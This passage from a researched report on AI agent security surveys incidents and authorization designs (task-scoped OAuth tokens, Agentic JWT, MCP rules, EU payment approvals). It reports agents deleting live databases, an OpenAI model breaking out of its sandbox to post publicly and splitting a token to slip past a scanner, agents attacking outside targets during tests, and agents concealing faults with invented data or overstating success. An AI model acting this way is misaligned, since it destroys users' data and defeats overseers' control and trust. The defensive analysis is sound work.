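But training can only use the attacks its developers have thought of. In a study described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282, yet the larger collection produced the weaker defence. In the worst case, unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult tasks after training on the larger collection and 11 after training on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. When they rewarded new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, standard attacks almost never worked, but attackers who kept revising for about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

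A limit outside the model doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The service in Hossen's experiment never read the attacker's note, so rewording the note would not have changed its decision. Khan recommended restricting Cline's agent to reading issues and suggesting labels, which would have prevented it from running a stranger's code, however persuasive the issue title. Other designs track which text influenced an action, so that a file from an outsider can't trigger a payment.

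Such limits work only if someone states in advance what the agent may do, which is difficult when a user asks it to "handle" her mail. Hossen's check would also have rejected a legitimate webhook address from the guide until the user repeated her request with the address in it. And it covers only the actions to which a service applies it, so an attacker could steer the agent to an unprotected page with the same effect.

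An attacker may also be able to work within the limits. If Dana asks her agent to send the accountant a summary of September's invoices, an injected instruction in one of them could make the agent report the wrong bank account for a supplier. The message would pass a check on the operation and the recipient, because both would match Dana's request. Preventing the mistake would depend on the model ignoring the instruction, or on Dana or the accountant comparing the summary with the invoice.

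## Agents that exceed their task with valid credentials

An agent can misuse its user's access without prompt injection or any other attack, as three incidents show. In July 2025, a coding agent wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In April 2026, another deleted a live database while working on a test system. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had published its results on a public website although its instructions limited it to an internal chat.

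### What counts as a rogue agent

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. Its tenth entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents", which security companies explain differently. Auth0, which sells login software, describes "compromised agents that deviate from their intended scope". Snyk's *Rogue agents*, an online lesson, describes malicious or compromised agents. Both descriptions suggest that somebody has tampered with the agent. Aikido also includes "misaligned" agents, whose behaviour departs from what their users want. Its examples include an agent that deletes backups to cut costs.

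*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the entry with the words "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cites the 2025 deletion at Replit. That example fits the wider reading because nobody had compromised the agent.

A rogue agent, as the term is used here, exceeds its task without an outsider's influence, unlike an injected agent. It may be wrong about what a command will do, misread what its user wants, or pursue the user's goal by means the user would have refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, attributes most such behaviour in coding to overeagerness and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Servers behave similarly, carrying out any request that a valid token permits.

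### The Replit deletion

Replit's service lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. In posts on X, he said he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

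Replit had already given the agent access to the project's database to build the application. Because Replit had not yet separated the development and live databases, this access covered both. Lemkin had stated the code freeze only in his conversation with the agent, so the database could not enforce it.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and recovered the data. The agent's wrong advice could have been a simple error. But Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up faults with invented data, which may be what OWASP meant by "concealment".

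Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. With both changes, the software would enforce Lemkin's restriction instead of relying on the agent to follow it.

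### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X about 30 hours after the event. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. By Crane's account, it went on as follows:

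1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent Railway a request to delete the volume, with the token attached. The volume held the live database.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway did not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so this one could also delete storage. He also says nothing warned him of this when he created it. Railway's server checked the token, which was valid and had permission for the deletion. The server did not ask for confirmation or treat live data differently from test data.

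The token belonged to PocketOS, but nobody had given it to the agent for this job. Under the bearer rule, Railway accepted it anyway.

Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

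When Crane wrote his post, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, and the AI Incident Database also credits Railway with helping recover it. The agent had therefore deleted every recent backup that Crane could reach, but other copies remained.

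### Whether the agent, the user or the token was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems, and his project had its own written rules against destructive actions, but the agent still ran the deletion. He also lists earlier complaints, including a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent kept executing commands after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's staff acknowledged a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent.

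His best-known evidence is the agent's "confession". When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns readers to be careful with details that come from the chatbot itself. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the record in front of it, and that explanation may not match what caused the action. The request to Railway is much stronger evidence of what the agent did than the confession is of why the agent did it.

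The text also overstates how clear the rules were. The rule it quotes bans destructive "git commands", which change a project's code history, unless the user asks for them, so it doesn't literally cover deleting a storage volume. A careful programmer would apply the rule even more strictly to that deletion, but an agent that assumes anything not clearly forbidden is allowed might not.

Crane was partly at fault. His company left a token in a file the agent could read, and its only backup outside Railway's volume was three months old. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, which is believable, since few people would expect a token for web domains to be able to delete a database.

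Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered Crane on X within minutes: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals test how an AI system behaves. But if Crane described the tokens correctly, any program holding this one could have deleted the volume, whether or not it used AI, so evals would not have removed the risk. Railway then added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The delay gives customers time to notice a mistake, but each token still has the same permissions.

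The token's design seems the most serious of these faults because it let the agent delete a database on a wrong guess. A better model might have stopped and asked Crane what to do, but a token limited to managing web domains would have blocked the deletion whatever the model did. A confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself would have given Crane a chance to refuse.

### The model that posted to GitHub

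OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company was testing internally. The model could work on a problem for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one test, it found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

The model's instructions allowed it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results to GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that anyone can read. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, and it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox before opening the pull request.

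The mistake resembles prompt injection, but no attacker was involved. The contest's organisers had written ordinary directions for human entrants, and the model put those directions ahead of its user's limit. Earlier OpenAI models had failed harmlessly because they could not find a way through the sandbox and gave up on submitting to GitHub. This model was more persistent and skilled, and it published its submission.

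OpenAI has not said which GitHub account or credential the model used. GitHub accepted the request and could not check it against a rule that applied only inside OpenAI. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Unlike PocketOS, which could recover its data, OpenAI could not undo the disclosure of the method.

In another run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. It said in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

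OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well as a run went on, and it trained the new model to retain them. It also added monitoring and restored limited access. In mid-July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then.

### Agents that broke in without a user's account

OpenAI also tested the new safeguards by replaying earlier tasks. The safeguards missed some minor cases, one of which shows the limit of rogue behaviour in the sense used here. The model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines without a good reason. It got into machines belonging to the employee it worked for, but failed to get into those of other employees. An ordinary authorization check can block access to colleagues' machines, which the employee has no right to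 use, but not to her own, which she may use whenever she likes.

Several widely reported incidents of 2026 were of the second kind, except that the agents succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists three. Agents that had escaped from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organizations during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics and reached non-public files.

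The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack, and AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools.

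These agents also exceeded their tasks, perhaps for similar reasons. But they were not acting through a user's account at the target, so the target did not mistake their requests for something its own user wanted. The weaknesses were in the target's defences and the test's containment. Fixing those would not have helped PocketOS, where the agent used its user's own token and Railway's software worked as designed.

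### How often agents overstep

Most published rates of agents exceeding their task come from tests. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates in the table below range from zero to almost 30%. The highest comes from an AISI test that Help Net Security reported in September 2026. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and watched whether it would attack targets outside the challenge. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others use, in 29.2% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

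In its attacks, Astra made up identities, sent harmless contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust, and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. None of this reached a real person, because other language models simulated the developers, the websites and every reply.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's system card gave lower figures from the same AISI evaluation. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither publication explains why the 12% rate is so far below 29.2%. The difference between the system card's two results shows how much the wording of a task matters. Because Astra rarely attacked once the instructions were explicit, the headline's phrase "despite being told not to" is misleading as a description of most of the attacks.

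OpenAI's own tests covered other kinds of overstepping, and in those Astra did better than the older model:

| Test | What counted as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hard hacking challenge with apparent internet access | Completing an attack on an outside target | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI, hard hacking challenge with a planted shortcut | Making a serious attack on a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
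| OpenAI, office task blocked by an access error or similar warning | Looking for a way around the block | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, office task after an automatic reviewer refused an action | Retrying the action or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, office software with ambiguous tasks and the usual rules on asking first | Any of several harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorized purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
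| OpenAI, replay of its employees' coding tasks | An action to which a reasonable user would strongly object | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two rows both cover hard hacking tasks, but the models rank in opposite order. Differences in ability may explain part of this, because AISI counted only completed attacks and a weaker model might try and fail. But AISI also found more attack activity of every kind from Astra. A model's behaviour in one setting seems to be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even when the settings look similar. OpenAI warns that the zero it recorded for Astra on the planted shortcut does not show that Astra would respect other limits.

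The 29.2% figure would be a bad estimate for an office agent like Dana's. AISI chose a task on which earlier attempts had failed, in a field where the work involves attacking systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The attacks also didn't use a user's login, so the test measured whether Astra stayed within its task, not what it did with someone's account. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified some attacks as harmless or not forbidden, which fits the habit OpenAI describes in coding.

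Nobody was there to answer the model's questions during the test. According to the system card, Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead on that basis, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. The test is closer to real conditions for an agent that works overnight unsupervised than for one whose user is present and could refuse permission.

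Astra also often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The test would be weak evidence of how Astra behaves in real use if it attacked only after concluding that nothing was real. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real environments as simulated before going beyond their limits. AISI concludes that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

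OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026 because of this kind of behaviour, according to Punto Informatico. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By early December, OpenAI had put a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on general release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The September rates therefore describe a model that is no longer OpenAI's newest, and they may not hold for its successor.

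The last row of the table covers the test closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had each new model redo the final turn, and used another model to grade what it did. Astra received 34 serious flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. Astra also received less serious flags, often for overstating success, on 13.6% of tasks.

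These rates also have limits. The employees work at an AI company and may give agents unusual tasks and access. A language model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but excluding these tasks did not remove Astra's advantage. The grader may also have missed some cases.

OpenAI's published examples from this replay closely resemble the real incidents. One user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Another user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every action the helper's connections offered, turned off approval for all of them and scheduled the helper to run. This gave the helper much the same freedom as the agent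 in Zenity's AgentForger attack. In a third case, an application rejected a request to add fake users for testing, and Astra used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database.

Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, which the PocketOS agent also did just before the deletion. The agent searches the user's own files before it sends any request, so the service that accepts the token cannot detect the search.

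## Tokens that name the agent and the task

An ordinary access token names a user and a class of operations, so a service can't use it to refuse an action that the user is allowed to take but never asked the agent to take. A task-specific token also names the agent and the job. If Dana's agent held one that covered only reading September's invoices, the file service would refuse to share the payroll, whether the agent had gone rogue or had obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice. Most of the technical parts for such tokens already exist. Deciding what to write in them is harder, because someone has to turn a loosely worded request into exact permissions.

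### Why a running session does not prove permission

Agent software keeps its own sessions, separate from the user's login. Each session holds the conversation, the agent's plan, unfinished files, open connections and stored tokens, so that the agent can continue after a crash or on another machine. It does not record whether the agent still has permission to do the work.

Suppose that on Monday Dana tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoices as they arrive. On Wednesday she finds that the supplier overcharged her company, and she cancels the job in the company's approval system. That night the agent's server restarts. The software reloads the plan, uses a refresh token to get a new access token, and pays the next invoice. Each part worked as designed, but none checked whether Dana had cancelled the job.

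To check this, the company needs a separate record of the delegated task, showing who asked for it, what it covers, when it ends and whether that person has cancelled it. The authorization server could check that record before issuing each token. If tokens lasted five minutes, Dana's cancellation would take full effect within that time. An agent could still make many payments in five minutes, so a payment service would do better to check the record before each payment.

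An expiry time is a poor substitute for such a record. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may remain valid after a task is finished or expire in the middle of a long one. They add that the same call may be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth.

### What OAuth already provides

Several OAuth standards cover parts of this record. RFC 8693 (2020) defines token exchange, which lets an application trade one token for another. The new token can include an actor claim, which names the party acting for the user. A token for Dana's agent would name Dana as the user and the agent as the actor, so the file service could tell the agent's requests from her own.

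If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, the second would become the current actor and the first would appear nested inside the claim. Under the standard, a service bases its decision on the user and the current actor and treats earlier actors as background information. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) says the standard leaves implementers to decide how to enforce the chain.

Rich authorization requests, defined in RFC 9396 (2023), replace a broad scope such as `files.read` with a structured description of the permission. The description could give the operation and folder for a file, or the amount and payee for a payment. Each service defines the descriptions it accepts.

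An audience restriction names the service a token is meant for. If the mail service receives a token meant for the file service, the mail service must reject it. This stops a dishonest or hacked service from using the tokens it receives at other services. It doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token at the right service, as the Drift thief did at Salesforce.

Unlike these standards, tokens called macaroons guarantee that a second agent gets less authority than the first, because a holder can add restrictions, such as a recipient or a deadline, but can't remove any. Macaroons work only if the receiving service can interpret the restrictions. They resemble the capabilities that Hardy proposed for Tymshare's compiler.

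### Two tokens for Dana's invoices

Suppose Dana's assistant uses a connector to reach the file service. An ordinary token for it might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "files.read files.share",
  "iat": 1790845200,
  "exp": 1790848800
}
```

The authorization server named in `iss` signs the token, so nobody can change it unnoticed. The `sub` field identifies the user, `client_id` the application and `aud` the service. The last two fields give the issue and expiry times in seconds, here an hour apart.

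A task-specific token could combine the OAuth parts described above:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "iat": 1790845200,
  "exp": 1790845500,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" },
  "task": "summarise-september-invoices",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "file_access",
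      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "/invoices/2026-09"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `act` field names the agent, and `cnf` holds a fingerprint of the agent's key, used for proof of possession. The `task` field is invented for this example, since neither RFC 8693 nor RFC 9396 defines one. The final part lets the agent read one folder. The table shows what happens when the agent tries to share the payroll.

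| Check at the file service | Ordinary token | Task-specific token |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine, current and meant for this service? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the sender hold the matching key? | Not checked | Yes |
| May Dana share the payroll? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the token permit sharing? | Yes | **No** |
| Does the token cover the payroll file? | Not checked | **No** |
| Result | The service shares the file | The service refuses |

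Either failed check is enough to refuse the request, whatever the agent's reason for making it. Naming the agent would not have been enough without the permission details, because the right agent used the right key to request something it was not permitted to do.

The token also lets the service distinguish this request from a legitimate one. If Dana later asks the agent to send the payroll to her accountant, the authorization server can issue a token for sharing that file with the accountant's address. The service can then allow that share and refuse one to `r.lang@outside.example`.

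Surapani and colleagues explain why it helps to give the service this information. A check close to the model can use the whole conversation, but other software may bypass it. A check at the service is much harder to bypass, but it often has only a credential to examine. A task-specific token gives the service some of the missing context.

A task-specific token limits an agent only if the agent has no broader credential. An agent in Dana's browser uses her cookie, which has no such limits, so the file service would have to give the agent a separate session. A task-specific token would not have saved PocketOS's database if the company had still left the more powerful token in a file the agent could read.

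### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many assistants reach their connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect how much of this a service can use. MCP's July 28, 2026, revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026).

The 2026-07-28 revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, but the user's OAuth grant and the agent's saved work continue as before. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that applications no longer make an opening exchange or attach a session identifier to their requests. Each request now includes everything a server needs to process it, so any of a provider's servers can answer. Each request also includes the application's name and version, but in Composio's example the application writes these itself as plain text, so they don't prove who sent the request.

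Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. An application that connects to a protected server over the web must name that server when it asks for a token, and send the token with every request. The server must not accept or pass on tokens issued for anyone else. This protection depends on the authorization server supporting it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Programs that communicate with the agent directly on the user's computer take their credentials from local settings instead.

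When a token lacks the scopes a request needs, the server should refuse the request and list the required scopes. The application should then ask for a new token that combines those scopes with all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose one permission when it gains another. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this process as support for long tasks whose needs change.

But this also lets a token's permissions grow as the work continues. If Dana approves sharing for one file under a general scope such as `files.share`, the assistant may still be able to share other files afterward. A task-specific design would instead give the agent a separate permission that ended with that step. Tokens in the MCP specification are also ordinary bearer tokens.

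### How Agentic JWT ties a token to an agent and a step

Agentic JWT is Goswami's proposal for tokens that identify both an agent and its place in an approved process. JWT stands for JSON Web Token, the format of Dana's two tokens above. The design relies on a checksum, a short value computed from a piece of data that changes if the data changes. It works as follows:

1. **Registering the agent.** A developer sends the authorization server the agent's prompt template, tools and settings. The server computes a checksum from them and stores it with the agent's public key.
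2. **Registering workflows.** The developer also registers the sequences of steps that the application may carry out.
3. **Tracking the work.** While the application runs, a small library inside it records which agent is active and which step it has reached.
4. **Requesting a token.** When an agent needs an outside service, the library computes the agent's checksum again. It sends this to the authorization server with the application's own credentials and the current step.
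5. **Checking the agent.** The authorization server confirms that the checksum matches, that the step belongs to an approved workflow and that the chain of agents leading to it is intact. It then issues an "intent token" with these details.
6. **Checking the request.** The agent signs its request with its private key. The service verifies the token and the signature, and uses the workflow details to decide whether to allow the request.

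For Dana's summary, the token might name an invoice reader at the "read invoices" step. If someone had changed the agent's prompt or added a tool, the checksum would no longer match and the authorization server would refuse to issue a token. The server would also refuse if the agent requested a token to share the payroll, because the workflow has no such step.

The agent could also use the token it already had to try to share the payroll. To stop it, the file service would have to treat sharing as outside "read invoices". In Goswami's published example, the intent token has the same scope as the ordinary one, so the workflow details have to supply the narrower limit. Services that can't process those details can ignore them and treat the token as an ordinary one. This makes the system easier to adopt, but the added protection can be lost without any visible error.

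The checksum does little against prompt injection. Dana's invoices aren't part of the agent's registered prompt, so an injected agent has the same checksum as an uncompromised one. Goswami partly acknowledges this. Applications fill blanks in prompt templates with the user's words or the output of tools, and it is difficult to tell a legitimate addition from an injected instruction. He writes that his method for telling them apart still needs testing in a range of real situations. Dana would depend on the limits of the workflow for protection against a malicious invoice.

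The link to the user's intent is also weaker than the name suggests, because the "intent" in the token is a workflow that a developer registered in advance. In Goswami's example, the token's subject is a vulnerability scanner, and the chain of delegation begins with another agent and includes no person. The token can show that an agent has reached an approved step, but not that Dana asked for the work.

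Goswami tested the design on an application with four agents that looked for known weaknesses in software and installed fixes. GitHub doesn't support the new tokens, so he put a substitute server in front of it to check them. He listed 12 threats, including stolen tokens, injected instructions and agents skipping steps, and ran the attacks first with ordinary tokens and then with Agentic JWT. He reports that Agentic JWT blocked every threatening request. He gives the added delay as under one millisecond in one place and under two in another.

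The paper leaves the full results to a later journal article. It doesn't report how many times Goswami ran each attack or how often the system refused legitimate requests. The claim of 100% therefore shows only that the checks can stop the attacks their designer chose. It gives little evidence of how well they would stop an attacker who adapts, or how often they would block honest users. Goswami has a patent application pending on the system.

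Registration would be a burden for many companies. A developer has to register each new workflow, and register an agent again whenever its prompt, tools or settings change. Developers can switch off workflow tracking, but they then lose protection against some of the threats. Agentic JWT seems best suited to applications that repeat the same process, such as Goswami's, and less suited to an office assistant that may get a different request every hour.

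### Which requirements remain unmet

Surapani and colleagues offer a broader test for such designs. They divide the parties to an agent's action into five layers: the user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents that help it, and the services they use. In Dana's case, these could be Dana, her company, the assistant, a second agent that reads PDFs, and the file service. Authority should pass down through the layers and narrow at each one.

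The review then proposes seven requirements. The last column of the table gives its ratings for MCP with OAuth inside a single organization.

| Requirement | What it would mean for Dana | MCP with OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The service can trace a request through each agent back to her | Partial |
| Explicit delegation | The permission names the operation, the files and the task | Substantial, but without the task |
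| Narrowing | The PDF reader gets less access than the main agent | None |
| Limits on combined use | The agent can't combine permitted information in ways the task doesn't need | None |
| Time limits | Access ends when the summary is finished or she cancels it | Substantial, but tied to the clock |
| Independent checks | Something other than the agent decides whether each action may go ahead | Substantial |
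| Protected records | Her company can reconstruct what happened from records the agent can't alter | Partial |

The limit on combined use is the least satisfied requirement. The reviewers compared ten families of security mechanisms and rated none above "partial" for it. Most of the other requirements have workable mechanisms inside one organization. Attribution, time limits and protected records tend to fail when a task crosses into another organization, because the two have no shared way to trace requests, withdraw permissions or match their logs. Researchers have built several systems that check each action independently, but no standard ensures that every agent's actions go through one.

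These ratings are judgements about published work, not test results. Two of the reviewers assigned them separately and then settled nine disagreements among the 70 ratings. They also wrote the requirements, which they invite others to criticise.

Ordinary practice lags further behind. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A service that receives a shared key can't identify which agent sent the request or which task it was for.

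The standards were also incomplete in August 2026. Token exchange and rich authorization requests were finished, but OAuth 2.1, the basis for MCP's authorization, was still an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, due to be submitted for approval in December. The broadest IETF document on the subject, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, was a draft that no working group had adopted. Otsuka and colleagues had found in April that its security sections were unfinished.

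The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper that listed five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation, and its AI centre had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. A company can therefore build task-specific tokens for its own systems, but it can't expect outside services to be able to interpret them.

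### Who turns a request into permissions

The main objection to task-specific tokens is that someone must translate each request, such as Dana's for a summary, into specific permissions, such as read access to `/invoices/2026-09`. If the translation is wrong, the token grants the wrong permissions.

In one of the review's examples, a user asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". The agent finds a flight for $847, and its permission allows it to spend up to $1,500. That limit is sensible, but it was added in translating the request into a permission; the user never mentioned one. A limit of $800 would have blocked the booking, and one of $15,000 would have allowed a very bad purchase.

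A developer can write the permissions in advance, as in Agentic JWT. This is reliable for familiar tasks but doesn't cover unexpected requests. A language model could handle more of those. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a research system that divides a request into parts and derives exact permissions from them. They warn that a request may be divided in several reasonable ways, and that a manipulated prompt may lead the system to ask for more permissions than the user wanted. The system that derives the permissions could then be vulnerable to prompt injection, much like the agent that the token is supposed to restrict.

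A designer can reduce that danger by giving the translator only Dana's words and running it before the agent opens any outside material. A malicious invoice then cannot affect the token. But if Dana pastes in instructions from a website, the translator will treat them as hers.

This order of work also fails when the agent can't know in advance what it will need. An invoice may refer to a delivery note in another folder, which the agent would need permission to open. By then the agent has read the invoice, so an attacker may have influenced its request for more access. Letting the agent approve its own request would defeat the purpose of the token.

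The translator also needs information about how the service organises its data. "September's invoices" could mean invoices dated in September, those that arrived in September, or everything in a folder with that name. An authorization server that handles logins for many services usually lacks the information to tell which meaning fits. The file service has the details of its own folders but not Dana's request. The two could use a shared vocabulary, or the authorization server could send a proposed permission to the file service for checking. The review found no widely accepted vocabulary for this.

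Errors become more likely as tasks need more permissions. Suppose a translator gets each permission right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would then get at least one permission wrong in about 18% of tasks that need ten permissions (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Hossen's experiment tested the check at the service but hardly tested this translation, because his authorized tasks followed two fixed sentence patterns. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed way to evaluate systems that narrow an agent's permissions. They recommend measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the work users must do, as well as the attacks blocked.

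Even an imperfect translator can improve on a standing grant. If it mistakenly gave Dana's agent every invoice from the past year, the agent still couldn't reach the payroll. Simple distinctions, such as reading versus sending or one folder versus a whole account, would probably prevent much of the harm with fewer translation errors. If permissions are too narrow, though, users who keep running into refusals may choose "Allow All".

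### When the permitted action is the mistake

Even a correct translation leaves the agent some choices, which it can make badly. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what the agent will do, because the same model may respond differently to the same input.

Suppose Dana asks her agent to delete duplicate invoices from the September folder. The agent's token names Dana, the agent, the task, the folder and the delete operation. The agent finds two invoices from one supplier for the same amount and treats them as duplicates, but they were for separate deliveries. When it asks to delete the second, the file service allows it because the request matches the token.

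A narrower token would not have solved this, because it would have had to list the duplicates, and finding them was the job Dana gave the agent. A backup would let her recover the invoice if she noticed the loss. She would be more likely to prevent the mistake if the service showed her both invoices before deleting one.

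## Asking the user to approve a single action

With step-up approval, the agent does ordinary work without interruption, but the service asks the user for a new confirmation before a consequential action. The user can then stop an action even if her permissions and the agent's token both allow it. For example, the service could show Dana both invoices before deleting one.

For the confirmation to work, Dana must be the person who answers it, the description she sees must match what will happen, and the service must then carry out only that action. The description must also include enough information for her to decide. "Delete invoice 1182?" could be accurate and still leave out the fact that the invoice was for a separate delivery.

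### How European rules tie an approval to one payment

Payment providers in the European Union already have to ask for approvals of this kind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires them to authenticate a customer with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

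For online payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either voids the code. Suppose Dana approves a payment of €4,200 to a supplier, and malware replaces the supplier's account number on its way to the bank. The code no longer matches, so the bank must refuse the payment. An ordinary login code would have worked for either payment.

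The regulation also covers the other two conditions. Providers must protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering and ensure that a breach of one kind of evidence does not compromise the others. If the customer uses a phone for several purposes, providers must also take precautions against someone compromising the phone.

Payrolls are harder because one approval may cover thousands of payments. The European Banking Authority has ruled that the code for such a batch must depend on every payee's account number, and that changing, adding or deleting any of them voids the code. But the regulation mentions only the total amount. Under that wording, someone could move €500 from one employee's salary to another's and the code would remain valid. A bank could make the code depend on each amount as well, since the Authority notes that the regulation does not prescribe a technical solution.

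Dynamic linking doesn't help when a fraudster persuades Dana to approve the payment herself. The EU was close to adopting new payment rules in December 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The rules would require a provider to refund a consumer deceived by a fraudster posing as that provider, if she reported the fraud promptly. They would not give victims of investment or romance scams the same right to a refund.

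### Agents that asked the wrong person

A bank sets up its customer's phone or password in advance, but an agent that takes orders by chat may have little more than a name to identify the person giving them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several OpenClaw agents with their own email accounts, files and access to the Discord chat service. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

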